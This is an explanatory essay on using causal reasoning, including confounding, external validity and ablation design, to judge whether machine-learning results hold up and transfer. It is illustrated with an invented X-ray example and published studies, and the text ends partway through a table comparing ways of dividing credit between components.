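# Using causal assumptions to judge whether machine-learning results transfer and what ablation studies show

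## What it means for a machine-learning result to be causal and to transfer

Causal inference is the study of how to distinguish the effects of a change from things that merely occur alongside it. Most empirical work in machine learning depends on it. Researchers change one part of how a model learns, see a better score, and conclude that the change caused the improvement. Readers often expect the same change to produce a similar improvement on their own data. Either conclusion can be wrong even if all the numbers in the paper are accurate.

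In an invented example, a team trains a model to recognize pneumonia in chest X-rays. The team adds a data-cleaning step that deletes training images whose labels look wrong, and the model's accuracy rises from 70% to 80%. A hospital that is building a model from its own X-rays reads about this and asks whether it should adopt the step. The cleaning step is the *treatment*, meaning the change whose effect the hospital wants to know, and accuracy is the *outcome*. The team's data, model and working conditions form the *source* setting, and the hospital's form the *target*.

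The hospital's question combines three questions, and a yes to one does not settle the next. The first is whether accuracy rose at all. If the team scored each version on a separate set of 100 images, the standard error of the difference is about six percentage points, so a ten-point gap could be luck. With 10,000 images each, the standard error is about 0.6 points, and luck in the choice of test images is no longer a plausible explanation. The second is whether the cleaning step raised the accuracy. The team may also have trained the second model for twice as long, which could explain the gain. The third is whether the step will raise accuracy at the hospital, where the patients, the scanners and the people who label the images are different.

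### Observing and intervening

Suppose the hospital collects results from 200 teams that work on similar models. Models from the 100 teams that used the step read 80% of X-rays correctly on average, compared with 70% for the 100 teams that skipped it. If x is using the step and y is reading an X-ray correctly, the hospital has estimated P(y | x), the probability of a correct reading among models whose makers chose to use the step. It needs P(y | do(x)), the probability of a correct reading if someone made every team use the step, including teams that would have skipped it.

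*The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012) defines the second quantity, P(y | do(x)), by an operation on a model. The model has one equation for each variable, which determines the variable's value from its direct causes and some background factors. The operation do(x) replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves the other equations unchanged. P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y in this altered model. Intervening therefore stops X's usual causes from affecting X, whereas observing X = x selects the cases in which those causes produced that value.

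The two come apart when teams with large computing budgets both adopt the cleaning step and train their models for longer. Sorted by training length, the 200 results might look like this:

| | Used the step | Did not use it |
|---|---|---|
| Long training | 82% (80 teams) | 78% (20 teams) |
| Short training | 72% (20 teams) | 68% (80 teams) |
| All teams | 80% | 70% |

Within each of the first two rows, the step adds four points, although the raw gap is ten. Half of all teams train long, so if every team used the step the average would be 0.5 × 82 + 0.5 × 72 = 77%, and if none did it would be 0.5 × 78 + 0.5 × 68 = 73%. The other six points come from long training, which adds ten points and is more common among teams that use the step (80% versus 20%). Computing budget is a *confounder* here, a variable that influences both treatment and outcome and so creates an association between them that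 is not an effect of one on the other.

Calendar time plays this role in research on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) point out in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* that newer model families need much less computation to reach a given benchmark score. Their architectures may not explain all of this gain, because over the same years developers also tuned their training data more and more toward the benchmark tasks. Models with newer architectures would therefore have scored somewhat higher even if the architectures had contributed nothing.

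### Causal graphs

A *causal graph* shows such assumptions so that others can check them. Each variable is a point, and an arrow from A to B means that A directly influences B. The graph for the table has arrows from budget to both the cleaning step and training length, and from each of those to accuracy. Paths through a causal graph are built from three kinds of pieces, which need different handling.

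In a *chain*, A → B → C, A affects C through B. The cleaning step lowers the share of wrong labels, which raises accuracy. An analyst who compares only teams whose data ended up with the same share of wrong labels holds B fixed, and will find no effect along this chain even though the step works.

In a *fork*, A ← B → C, one variable drives two others, as budget drives both cleaning and long training. The resulting association is spurious if read as the effect of cleaning, so it is right to hold a variable on the path fixed. Comparing teams within the rows of the table did this by holding training length fixed, which lies on the path from budget to accuracy.

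In a *collider*, A → B ← C, two variables affect a third. A and C do not become associated through B unless someone selects cases by the value of B or of something B affects. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, illustrate this with two independent coin tosses and the information that at least one came up tails. The second coin must then be tails if the first is heads, but has only a 50% chance of tails if the first is tails. The coins are now dependent, although neither affects the other. The hospital would face the same problem if journals accepted only papers that had a novel method, such as the step, or high accuracy. Every published paper without the step would then report high accuracy, while papers with the step could report any accuracy. The step would therefore look harmful in the published papers even if it did nothing.

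Leaving an arrow out of a causal graph is a stronger assumption than drawing one, because it rules out a direct influence, whereas a drawn arrow allows for an influence that may turn out to be zero. In Pearl and Bareinboim's formulation, leaving Z out of the equation for Y is an empirical claim that varying Z does not change Y as long as Y's listed causes and background factors stay constant. The graph above has no arrow directly from budget to accuracy, so it represents the assumption that money improves accuracy only through cleaning and longer training. If rich teams also try more learning rates, that assumption is wrong, and comparing teams with equal training length would no longer remove all the confounding.

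### Why a correct effect can be wrong elsewhere

Suppose the team removes confounding by repeating its comparison with training length and everything else held fixed, over enough runs to rule out luck. If the ten-point difference remains, the step raised accuracy in the team's setting, but adopting it could still leave the hospital worse off.

Suppose the team's labels came from software that scanned old medical reports, and one in five was wrong. Deleting suspicious images helped a good deal. At the hospital, two radiologists check every label and almost all are right, so the images that look mislabeled are mostly correctly labeled images of rare presentations of the disease. Deleting them lowers accuracy by two points. Label quality is an *effect modifier*, a variable that changes the size of an effect and, in this case, its direction. It need not be a confounder, because it may not influence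 who chooses to delete suspicious images. Unlike a confounder, an effect modifier does not bias the estimate of the effect in the source setting, but it limits where that estimate applies.

Suppose that, in the survey of 200 teams, half of the teams in every cell of the table had poor labels and half had good ones. The average effect would then be (10 − 2) / 2 = 4 points, which matches the table. That average would be correct, but it would not describe any single team, since each would either gain 10 points or lose 2.

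König and colleagues build this dependence into their definition of a treatment effect. They write ψ for the *training recipe*, which is everything controllable about how a model is trained (data, architecture, random seeds and so on), y(a) for the outcome with the change a, and y(∅) for the outcome without it. The effect is

τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ],

where E stands for the average over whatever randomness remains. Since ψ appears in the formula, an effect belongs to a recipe, and nothing in the definition promises the same number for another one. The literature they review has cases where the number did change: conclusions about which training data to select can flip when researchers vary other hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). Failures to carry over are matters of external validity, one of the four kinds of validity they distinguish.

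A measured effect modifier can also help. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine a randomized trial in Los Angeles that estimates a treatment's effect for each age group. If the effect at a given age is the same in New York, where people are older on average, one can estimate the overall effect there by weighting the Los Angeles figures by the ages of New Yorkers. For a group of clinics where a quarter of the sites have poor labels, the same arithmetic gives an average effect of 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × (−2) = 1 point. This holds only if each of the two effects is the same at the clinics as at the source. *Selection diagrams*, which are causal graphs that mark what differs between settings, make this condition explicit.

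### Two kinds of ablation

The team carried out an *ablation* when it retrained its model without the cleaning step and compared the results. This is the usual way in machine learning to argue that a part matters. The idea comes from lesion studies of the brain. In the 1820s the French physiologist Pierre Flourens cut away parts of the brains of birds and rabbits and recorded what the animals could no longer do. The anatomist Franz Joseph Gall objected that losing an ability this way does not show that the missing part was solely responsible for it, as *Franz Joseph Gall on the Cerebellum* recounts. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (Hütten, Hölken and colleagues, 2025) credits Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, with bringing the term to technical systems.

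Researchers now use "ablation" for two different experiments. In a *component ablation*, they train a method again without one of its parts and compare the results, as the team did. In an *activation ablation*, they take a trained model and, without retraining it, overwrite part of its internal computation while it runs. In language models, a common target is the attention head, one of many parallel units that carry information between positions in a text. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) describes the standard procedure as setting a head to zero and measuring the change in task performance. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) also lists replacing the original value with an average over a set of inputs, replacing it with the value from a different input, and adding random noise to it.

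Component ablations and activation ablations are both interventions in the sense of do(x), but on different variables. A component ablation changes the training recipe and shows what the model would have become without a part, while an activation ablation shows how far one finished model relies on a part it already has. Only a component ablation can test the cleaning step, because no part of the trained network corresponds to it.

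Removing a part of a network before training and removing it afterwards can give very different results, because the network can learn to compensate only if it trains without the part. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, disabled units in trained image classifiers by setting their incoming weights to zero. In a small network that read handwritten digits with 94.6% accuracy, disabling a single one of the 20 units in the first hidden layer lowered accuracy by 44.5 points. In a much larger network, one round of further training after the damage recovered most of the lost accuracy, even with up to 80% of the filters in a layer disabled.

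Hütten and colleagues found a similar mismatch in DETR, a model that locates objects in images. DETR's encoder refines the features that an earlier network extracts from the image. The model's designers had reported that training it without any encoder blocks lowered average precision by only 3.9 points, less than comparable changes elsewhere. Hütten and colleagues therefore expected the encoder to be the least sensitive of the parts they tested in the trained model, but it was the most sensitive. Zeroing half the weights that feed its attention layers lowered a measure of how well predicted boxes overlap the true ones by 39 points. The two drops are not directly comparable because the metrics and the extent of the damage differ, but those differences don't explain the change in rank as easily.

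### What the data leave open

The table of 200 teams could also come from a different causal graph. In the earlier graph, a large budget led teams to train for longer. In this one, budget has no effect on training length. Teams that clean their data choose to train for longer because a model keeps improving for longer on clean data before it starts to memorize errors. Training length is now in the middle of a causal chain, so the longer training is part of the effect of adopting the cleaning step, and that effect is the full ten points, not four. The numbers in the table are the same under both graphs, so results from another thousand teams would not show which answer is right. Knowing how teams set their training length would help, as would an experiment that assigned the cleaning step at random and let teams train for as long as they liked.

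Pearl and Bareinboim write that causal assumptions "cannot be deduced from (nonexperimental) data". König and colleagues apply this point to the comparison between users and non-users of a treatment, which surveys like the hospital's rely on. The comparison is fair only if both groups would have done equally well under the same conditions, and observational data alone cannot test whether they would have.

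A good experiment in the source setting removes this difficulty but does not settle whether the result transfers. In a variation on their example, Pearl and Bareinboim suppose that the Los Angeles trial recorded language proficiency instead of age, and that proficiency differs between Los Angeles and New York. The recorded data are consistent with two explanations. If New Yorkers are older, the result may need reweighting. If their ages are the same and they acquire language skills earlier, the result transfers unchanged.

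If it has the resources, the hospital could train its model with and without the step and measure the difference. Otherwise, it might run the step on its own images and find that it deletes a fifth of them, as it did for the team. That may be because a fifth of the hospital's labels are also wrong, in which case the gain will recur, or because the images are unusual but correctly labeled, in which case the step will do harm. The hospital cannot tell which from the number of deleted images. Data alone cannot show whether the step caused the team's ten-point gain or whether it will help the hospital, so an answer to either question has to state the assumptions it rests on.

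## Stating the claim and choosing an experiment that can test it

A claim such as "adding mathematics data improves reasoning" is too vague to test because it leaves open how much data is added, what the data replaces, which models the claim covers and what counts as reasoning. To make it testable, a researcher has to specify the treatment, the control, the outcome and the training recipe.

In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) ran an experiment that fills all four. They retrained OLMo-2-1B, an openly documented language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They changed part of its pretraining data, the large body of text from which the model first learns to predict the next word.

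- Treatment: synthetic school-mathematics problems in place of 0.09% of the training text.
- Control: the same model trained without the change.
- Outcome: accuracy on new problems of the same kind.
- Recipe: the OLMo 2 architecture at 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 210 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly from the web.

The model that had seen the problems was significantly more accurate. It did slightly better even on problems that needed more steps than any in its training data.

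Under König and colleagues' definition, the effect here is the average accuracy of models trained by this recipe with the mathematics problems, minus the average accuracy of models trained by the same recipe without them. For example, if the two averages were 40% and 15%, the effect for that recipe would be 25 percentage points.

Abstracts often leave out the control, so readers can't tell what "adding" data was compared with. Suppose a team adds 20 billion tokens of mathematics to a recipe with 100 billion tokens of web text. If the control model trains on only the original 100 billion, the treated model trains for 20% longer, and some of its gain may come from the extra training. If the control gets another 20 billion tokens of web text, both models train for the same length, and the experiment compares mathematics with more web text. The first control suits a developer deciding whether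 to pay for a longer run, and the second suits one with a fixed training budget deciding which data to use.

Whether a claim holds depends just as much on the training recipe, including the size of the model. Bordt and Pawelczyk trained models of three other sizes with the same changes to the data. Only models with at least 546 million parameters could solve the problems. The claim that mathematics data improves reasoning would have been false for their smallest model, which had 179 million parameters.

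### Four kinds of validity

König and colleagues sort the ways in which a claim can fail into four kinds, which they take from the social sciences.

*Statistical validity* is whether the estimate is reliable given the number of observations. Suppose random starting values and data order make accuracy vary between training runs of the same recipe, with a standard deviation of two points. The difference between one run with mathematics data and one without has a standard deviation of 2.8 points, so a gain of three points could easily be due to chance. Testing both models on more questions would not reduce this variation, because it arises during training. Averaging eight runs of each version would reduce the standard deviation of the difference to one point.

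*Internal validity* is whether the estimate reflects a real causal effect in the setting studied. The claim lacks internal validity if the team also lowered the learning rate when it added the mathematics data, and the lower rate produced the gain.

*External validity* is whether the effect holds for the training recipe the reader cares about. For example, adding mathematics data may help a model trained on news articles but do nothing for one trained on web text that already contains plenty of mathematics.

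A study has *construct validity* if the treatment it applied and the outcome it measured are the ones named in the claim. For example, the added text may have consisted of step-by-step explanations, and explanations of chemistry might have worked equally well. The benchmark may also contain only short word problems in a fixed format, so a model can score higher by learning the format.

A well-run experiment protects mainly against the first two failures. *The necessity of construct and external validity for deductive causal inference* (Esterling, Brady and Schwitzgebel, 2025) illustrates this with an invented trial. A court sends a plain reminder to a random half of the people it has summoned for jury service, and a warning about fines and imprisonment to the other half. The warning raises turnout by 10%, and the researchers conclude that "enforcement messages cause juror turnout". But the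 warning was also longer than the reminder, which may have caused the increase. The court may also have counted excused absences as attendance. When the researchers repeat the trial in a richer county nearby, they find no effect.

Esterling and colleagues conclude that randomization alone establishes only that something about the treatment changed something about the measured outcome. A researcher needs further assumptions to name the cause and the effect and to say where the relationship holds. Similarly, a clean comparison of training runs shows only that a particular set of files changed a particular score. Calling the files "mathematics data" and the score "reasoning" requires a separate argument.

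### Substitutes for the full experiment

The direct test would be to train many full-size models with the mathematics data and many without it. This would take too much computation for the largest models, so researchers use designs that need less but rely on additional assumptions. The table gives König and colleagues' assessment of these designs in words. It lists only the threats to validity that each design introduces, so a kind of validity missing from a row can still fail for other reasons.

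| Substitute | Assumption | Validity at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller models | The effect is the same at full size, or changes with size in a predictable way | External |
| Cheaper treatment or outcome | The stand-in gives the same effect as the original | Construct |
| Comparison of public models | Models with and without the treatment would otherwise have done equally well, and the effect is similar across recipes | Mainly internal; also statistical and external |
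| Comparison of units within one run | Treating one unit does not affect the others, and treated and untreated units are comparable | Internal; also external, because an average may not fit any one unit |
| One run with a calculated control | Treating one unit does not affect the others, and the calculation is right | Internal; depending on the method, any of the others |

Researchers can control everything about experiments on smaller models and repeat them often enough to rule out luck. But these experiments alone cannot show whether their results extend to large models, and so far only some have. A team that tested mathematics data only on models with 179 million parameters would have concluded that the data was useless.

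Instead of pretraining a full-size model again with mathematics data, a team might save compute by *fine-tuning* a finished one, which means training it a little further on a small, specialized dataset. König and colleagues show how this can mislead in privacy research. To find out how much a model reveals about its training documents, researchers often fine-tune it on some documents for several passes. In pretraining, a model typically sees a document once, and it forgets most of what it saw early on. Fine-tuning therefore overstates how much the model reveals, and developers who rely on it may sacrifice performance to fix a problem that is smaller than it looks.

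Outcomes that are easier to measure carry a similar risk. Some methods estimate a model's benchmark score from a small subset of the questions, but these estimates fail for the most capable models. A developer who used them to choose among candidate models could miss the best one.

### Comparing public models

Another way to save computation is to study models that other people have already trained. Each model becomes a row in a dataset, with columns for its size, data, architecture and scores. The dataset is small because developers have trained few large models and often do not disclose what data they used. Fully describing a data mixture alone can take thousands of numbers, so researchers leave out most details of how each model was made and assume a simple relationship between the remaining details and the score.

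The larger problem is that calendar time confounds the comparison, because models with newer architectures also tend to be trained on data that fits the benchmarks more closely.

Developers can produce this fit directly. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that compares 10 million web documents with more than 14,000 benchmark examples and scores each document by its similarity to them. A classifier trained on these scores then ranks the rest of the data, and the language model is trained only on the top-ranked documents.

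In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) call such practices "training on the test task". The term covers any use of knowledge about a test during training, such as including practice questions in the same format. They distinguish it from cheating, where the test questions themselves end up in the training data.

They studied 56 models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, and divided them into those trained before and after November 2023. Around that time, developers' technical reports began to mention practices of this kind. The study used two benchmarks: MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and GSM8K, which consists of school-mathematics word problems. To compare models at equal computation, they fitted the equation

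A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + noise,

where A is accuracy, C is the computation used in pretraining, c is the point below which models only guess, and r is the accuracy of guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of newer models at equal computation. It came to 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, either about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks or about 600,000 mathematics problems. Older models improved much more than newer ones, and on both benchmarks the remaining gap between them was small and not statistically significant.

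This result alone could mean that heavy fine-tuning hides real differences between models. Two further experiments make that less likely to be the full explanation. In one, the researchers fine-tuned only some copies of the older models, which gave those copies an advantage similar to that of the newer models. Fine-tuning all the copies removed the advantage.

The other experiment changed the format of the questions. ARC Challenge and HellaSwag are usually scored by which answer text the model assigns the highest probability, and with that scoring newer models had no significant advantage. When the researchers instead listed the options and asked the model to pick one, as MMLU does, a large gap appeared. When they scored MMLU by the probability of the answer text, its gap disappeared. Leaked test questions are an unlikely explanation, since the questions stayed the same. The newer models'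 advantage came mostly from being better at answering multiple-choice questions, which is also a construct validity problem if MMLU is read as a test of knowledge.

The causal graph behind the study has arrows from date to computation and to test-task training, from computation to test-task training, and from all three to accuracy. Test-task training confounds a comparison of architectures, but in this graph it lies on a chain from date to accuracy. The researchers could therefore split the advantage of newer models into a part that runs through test-task training and a part that does not. The first part was 7.1 points on MMLU and 16.8 on GSM8K. The second was −0.4 points on MMLU (standard error 0.9) and 0.0 on GSM8K (standard error 3.2). The GSM8K estimate is much less precise and is still compatible with a real advantage of about six points.

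The split also assumes that further practice eventually stops helping. Otherwise, the fine-tuning would not leave all models equally prepared, because newer models had already practiced before it. On five harder benchmarks, the same fine-tuning reduced the gap every time but did not always close it. The gap shrank by only 19% on MMLU Pro and 33% on the hardest problems of the MATH benchmark, and both remaining gaps were statistically significant. MMLU Pro has ten options per question, while most of the practice questions had four. Cutting MMLU Pro to four options reduced the remaining gap from 2.4 to 1.6 points, which was no longer significant. This suggests that the practice material was a poor match for the test, though it does not rule out that newer models are also somewhat better in other ways.

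### Why equal fine-tuning changes the question

König and colleagues point out that this adjustment threatens construct validity. The original question was how pretraining affects what a model can do, but after fine-tuning, the scores measure how well each model adapts to the test task. Someone who uses the models as released still gets the newer models' higher scores, while a company that fine-tunes every model on its own task may see no difference. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider fine-tuning the more common case, since people rarely use pretrained models without adapting them.

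For the claim about mathematics data, the adjustment could remove the effect being tested. Suppose a team pretrains one model with mathematics data and one without, then fine-tunes both on 600,000 mathematics problems. The two may then perform equally well even though the mathematics data greatly improved the first model, because fine-tuning trained the second on mathematics too. The adjustment makes sense when training on the test task is a nuisance, as in a comparison of architectures, but not when that training is the treatment being studied.

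Fine-tuning also needs suitable practice material. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a method that avoids the need for most of this material by training each model on a single example from the benchmark and then using reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) on the remaining questions. Model rankings on GSM8K and on a second mathematics benchmark, MathQA, agreed better afterwards, although, as with fine-tuning, these are rankings of adapted models.

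### What remains after adjusting for date

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared developers, controlling for computation and release period. They estimated that DeepSeek used computation 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers, and Microsoft 60.5 times. Controlling for period removes the effect of changes that all developers shared. But if one developer fitted its data to the benchmarks more closely than others did in the same period, any resulting gain in scores would still count as efficiency.

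Developers also decide which models to train and publish. Some test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Publication is then a collider, and selecting on it makes their recipes look better than they are.

*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) examines how developers' choices of dataset size can distort estimates of how fast training methods improve. Such an estimate divides the yearly improvement in performance by the improvement that comes from more data. If developers with better methods tend to use less data, comparing public models understates the benefit of more data. The divisor is then too small and the estimated progress too large. Whitfill's first rough estimate is that progress is overstated about ninefold. Experiments that vary the amount of data while keeping the method fixed avoid this bias.

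### Comparisons within one training run

A single training run involves millions of documents, and for some questions each document can serve as a unit that either received the treatment or did not. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) used this approach in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* to measure memorization, which they define as the effect that training on a text has on the model's ability to predict it. They studied Pythia, a family of models whose developers published saved copies from many points in training.

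The researchers compared how predictions changed for training texts and held-out texts. Suppose the average log-probability of a batch of texts is −100 just before the model trains on them and −90 some time later, while the average for held-out texts rises from −104 to −98. The trained texts improved by 10 and the held-out texts by 6, so the estimated effect is 4. Comparing only the later values would give 8, because the trained texts were easier to predict from the start. The method assumes that both groups would have improved equally if the model had not trained on the batch. By this measure, larger models memorized more and for longer, and at the end of the first pass through the data, models best remembered the texts they had seen last.

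The method also requires that training on one document does not affect the outcome for another. Violations of this requirement, called *interference*, are hard to rule out because every document changes the same parameters used to process all the others. General learning does little harm to the estimate if it helps both groups equally. But if some held-out texts are near-copies of texts in the batch, training on the batch would also improve the model's performance on them, perhaps raising the held-out gain from 6 to 8. The estimated effect would then fall from 4 to 2, even though the model had memorized just as much of the batch.

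In some experiments, researchers calculate the control outcome instead of measuring it. In one kind of privacy audit, they randomly choose which of a set of marked texts to include in training. They can then calculate how many of the texts an attacker would identify correctly by guessing. If an attacker identifies more than that, it is evidence of a leak. Interference is still a threat, because training on one marked text may affect how the model treats another.

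Comparing documents cannot test the claim about mathematics data, because a reasoning score describes the whole model. Bordt and Pawelczyk instead ran ten experiments in the same training run, including one with mathematics problems. Each experiment made its own change to the training and had its own outcome, and together they changed 1.8% of the tokens. Interference here would mean, for example, that the texts added for a privacy experiment also changed the mathematics score.

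To check whether the experiments interfered with one another, Bordt and Pawelczyk took a partly trained model, trained it briefly on the data of one experiment at a time, and measured the outcomes of all of them. The check found interference between benchmarks, where training on the answers to ARC-Easy raised accuracy on ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points. They found no significant interference among their own experiments, excluding one on verbatim memorization for which the check was unsuitable. Brief extra training takes less compute than a full run but could miss interference that builds up over one. Bordt and Pawelczyk also warn that experiments which replace a large share of the data may alter the model as a whole, so the design is better suited to changing 0.09% of the data than 20%.

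### A checklist for abstracts

A reviewer can put these questions to an abstract that claims some change helps:

1. What is the control, and did it get the same amount of data, computation and tuning?
2. How many training runs support the result, and how much do runs of the same recipe vary?
3. If the comparison uses existing models, what else differs between those with and without the treatment, including their dates and their exposure to the test task?
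4. Would a narrower name for the treatment or outcome fit the evidence equally well, such as "synthetic word problems" for "mathematics data"?
5. Which recipes did the researchers test, and does the claim extend to others?
6. If they used a substitute for the full experiment, what does it assume, and did they check that assumption?

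## Removing components from a training method and dividing the credit

A new training method often combines several changes, and its main result compares all of them together with a baseline. Researchers use component ablations to find out which changes produced the gain. Suppose a team has chest X-rays with many wrong labels and uses two remedies. Component A deletes images whose labels look wrong. Component B is a training loss (the error that training tries to reduce) that gives less weight to labels the model assigns a very low probability. With both components, the model classifies 80% of test images correctly. Retrained without A, it classifies 77% correctly, and the team reports that A contributes three percentage points.

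Researchers call this design *leave-one-out*. If v(S) is the average score of models trained with the set of components S, and N is the set of all components, the leave-one-out effect of component i is

v(N) − v(N without i).

This is a treatment effect as König and colleagues define it, for a recipe that already contains all the other components. The three points are A's effect given B, given this data and architecture, and given these hyperparameters. That is the right number for someone who uses the full method and wonders whether to drop A. It does not show that:

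- A would help without B.
- The team could drop B as well and lose only B's own leave-one-out effect.
- A would help on other data or as part of a different system.
- The particular design of A matters, since a simpler way of deleting images might do as well.
- A works for the reason the team gives, which takes a different kind of test.

### Choices that change the result

Before running an ablation, a researcher has to decide what will replace the removed part, and this choice can greatly change the result. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, removed variational dropout from a recurrent highway network, a type of network that reads text word by word. Variational dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it memorizes less. Without it, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose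 from 63.5 to 71.7. With another kind of dropout in its place, perplexity was 63.0. Variational dropout therefore lowered perplexity by about eight points compared with leaving it out, but did not improve on the alternative. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, considers a swap of this kind the most rigorous form of ablation when a component has a natural, simpler counterpart.

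Removing a part often removes parameters and computation too, so the full method may win only because it is bigger. Researchers can compare versions with the same number of parameters, as Melis and colleagues did, or account for the computation each version uses. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a way to do the latter. The developers train the baseline at several scales and fit the curve

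L(C) = aC^b + c,

where L is the loss, C is the computation used in training and b is negative. If a modified recipe reaches some loss with computation C, they find the computation at which the baseline curve reaches the same loss and divide it by C. They call the result compute efficiency. Suppose a component lowers the loss to a level for which the baseline would need 20% more computation, but also makes training 30% more expensive. Its compute efficiency is 1.2 / 1.3 = 0.92, so the developers would do better to leave it out and spend the computation on a longer or larger baseline run.

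### Retuning each version

Hyperparameters that suit the full method may not suit the version with a component removed. Suppose removing a component lowers accuracy from 80% to 76% at the old learning rate, but only to 79% at a learning rate chosen for the smaller system. Removing it then lowers accuracy by four points if nothing else changes, but by only one point if the learning rate is retuned. Papers that tune the full method carefully and then ablate it at fixed settings report the four-point drop, which readers tend to mistake for the drop after retuning.

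Researchers recognized this problem early in work on the LSTM (long short-term memory), a 1997 design for recurrent networks. *LSTM* (2015) compared eight variants that each differed from the standard design in exactly one respect, and tuned every variant separately on every dataset.

By 2017, several newer designs had better published results than the LSTM on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text. Melis and colleagues gave each design the same number of parameters and tuned its hyperparameters with the same automatic search. The table shows perplexity on test data, where lower is better.

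| Design | Best earlier result near this size | Retuned, 24 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 (28 million parameters) | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 (24 million) | 62.2 |
| NAS (found by automated search) | 64.0 (25 million) | 59.7 |

The LSTM, the oldest design, went from last to first. Melis and colleagues had specified the model more carefully as well as tuning it, so tuning explains only part of its improvement. They think the highway network probably gained less because its designers had already tuned it more, but they could not rule out that their own setup favored LSTMs. On a third dataset, the designs finished close together and slightly behind the best published result, after training for about a tenth as long as the highway network's designers had used.

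Their results on a second dataset, WikiText-2, show that tuning a model on a different dataset is not enough. A one-layer LSTM reached a perplexity of 65.9 with hyperparameters tuned on WikiText-2 and 76.3 with those tuned on the Penn Treebank. With the Penn Treebank settings, it would have ranked behind both the highway network (75.6) and NAS (69.8).

Tuning at this level took thousands of training runs, even though Melis and colleagues searched only six or seven hyperparameters. That many runs is not feasible for a large language model. A paper can still report how many settings the team tried for each version, so that readers can tell when the full method was tuned with a hundred settings and the ablated version with one. The best result from a long search is also partly due to luck. When Melis and colleagues retrained their best models with the same hyperparameters and new seeds, they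 found that the original runs had scored about one standard deviation better than average on the validation data. Comparisons should therefore use scores from fresh runs.

### How many seeds

Suppose removing a component lowers accuracy by 0.5 points. The team trained each version with three seeds, and runs of the same version vary with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. The standard error of the difference is

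√(0.6²/3 + 0.6²/3) = √0.24 ≈ 0.49.

The gap is about one standard error, and a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.9 to 1.9 points. The component may have no effect, hurt performance slightly, or improve it by almost two points.

The same interval also does not justify the opposite conclusion, that the component is useless. Krishnamachari recommends choosing in advance the largest loss that would count as negligible, and removing a component only if the whole interval lies below that threshold. If the team would accept losing 0.3 points, an interval that reaches 1.9 does not support removal.

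Krishnamachari's rule is that a team needs about 8 / (Δ/s)² pairs of runs to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference Δ at the 5% level, where s is the standard deviation of the difference within a pair. If the two runs in a pair are independent, s is 0.6 × √2 ≈ 0.85 here, and the team needs about 23 pairs. It needs fewer if it can make the runs in a pair more alike, for example by feeding both versions the data in the same order. If this reduced s to 0.5, about eight pairs would be enough. Using the same seed for both versions does not guarantee the same data order, because removing a component that draws random numbers shifts every later draw. The data order therefore needs its own random number stream.

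Fixing the seed does not make training exactly repeatable. Graphics processors can add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. Melis and colleagues found that results varied almost as much with a fixed seed as when the seed also changed. They estimated the total variation at about 0.4 points of perplexity on the Penn Treebank and treated a gap of one point as reliable.

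Ablation tables are also prone to false discoveries because they contain many comparisons. If a team runs independent tests on ten components that do nothing, each at the 5% level, the chance that at least one appears to matter is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests.

### When two components overlap

Suppose the X-ray team has enough runs to ignore noise, and trains all four versions of its method.

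| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| Without A | 70% | 77% |
| With A | 78% | 80% |

Leave-one-out credits A with 80 − 77 = 3 points and B with 80 − 78 = 2, which together make up only half of the ten points the full method gained. The team could instead add each component to the baseline separately, a design known as *add-one-in*. This credits A with 78 − 70 = 8 points and B with 77 − 70 = 7, or 15 in total. Both sets of numbers are correct, but they differ because the components overlap. Once A has deleted most of the wrong labels, B has few left to discount.

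The *interaction* measures the overlap. It is the amount by which the joint effect differs from the sum of the separate effects:

80 − 78 − 77 + 70 = −5.

With two components, each component's leave-one-out effect equals its add-one-in effect plus the interaction. Here the interaction is −5, so the leave-one-out effects are 8 − 5 = 3 and 7 − 5 = 2.

Many papers add components one at a time and report the gain at each step, but these gains can depend on the order. Suppose components A and B together add 10 points. If researchers add A first, A gets 8 points and B gets 2. If they add B first, B gets 7 and A gets 3. The table looks complete because the gains sum to 10 either way, but the researchers could have made either component look like the main one by choosing the order.

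The table below compares this case with three others in which the full method also gains ten points. Its last column contains Shapley values, which split the interaction equally between the two components.

| Case | Baseline, A, B, both | Leave-one-out (A, B) | Add-one-in (A, B) | Interaction | Shapley (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 70, 76, 74, 80 | 6, 4 | 6, 4 | 0 | 6, 4 |
| Partly redundant | 70, 78, 77, 80 | 3, 2 | 8, 7 | −5 | 5.5, 4.5 |
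| Fully redundant | 70, 80, 80, 80 | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | −10 | 5, 5 |
| Fully synergistic | 70, 70, 70, 80 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 | +10 | 5, 5 |

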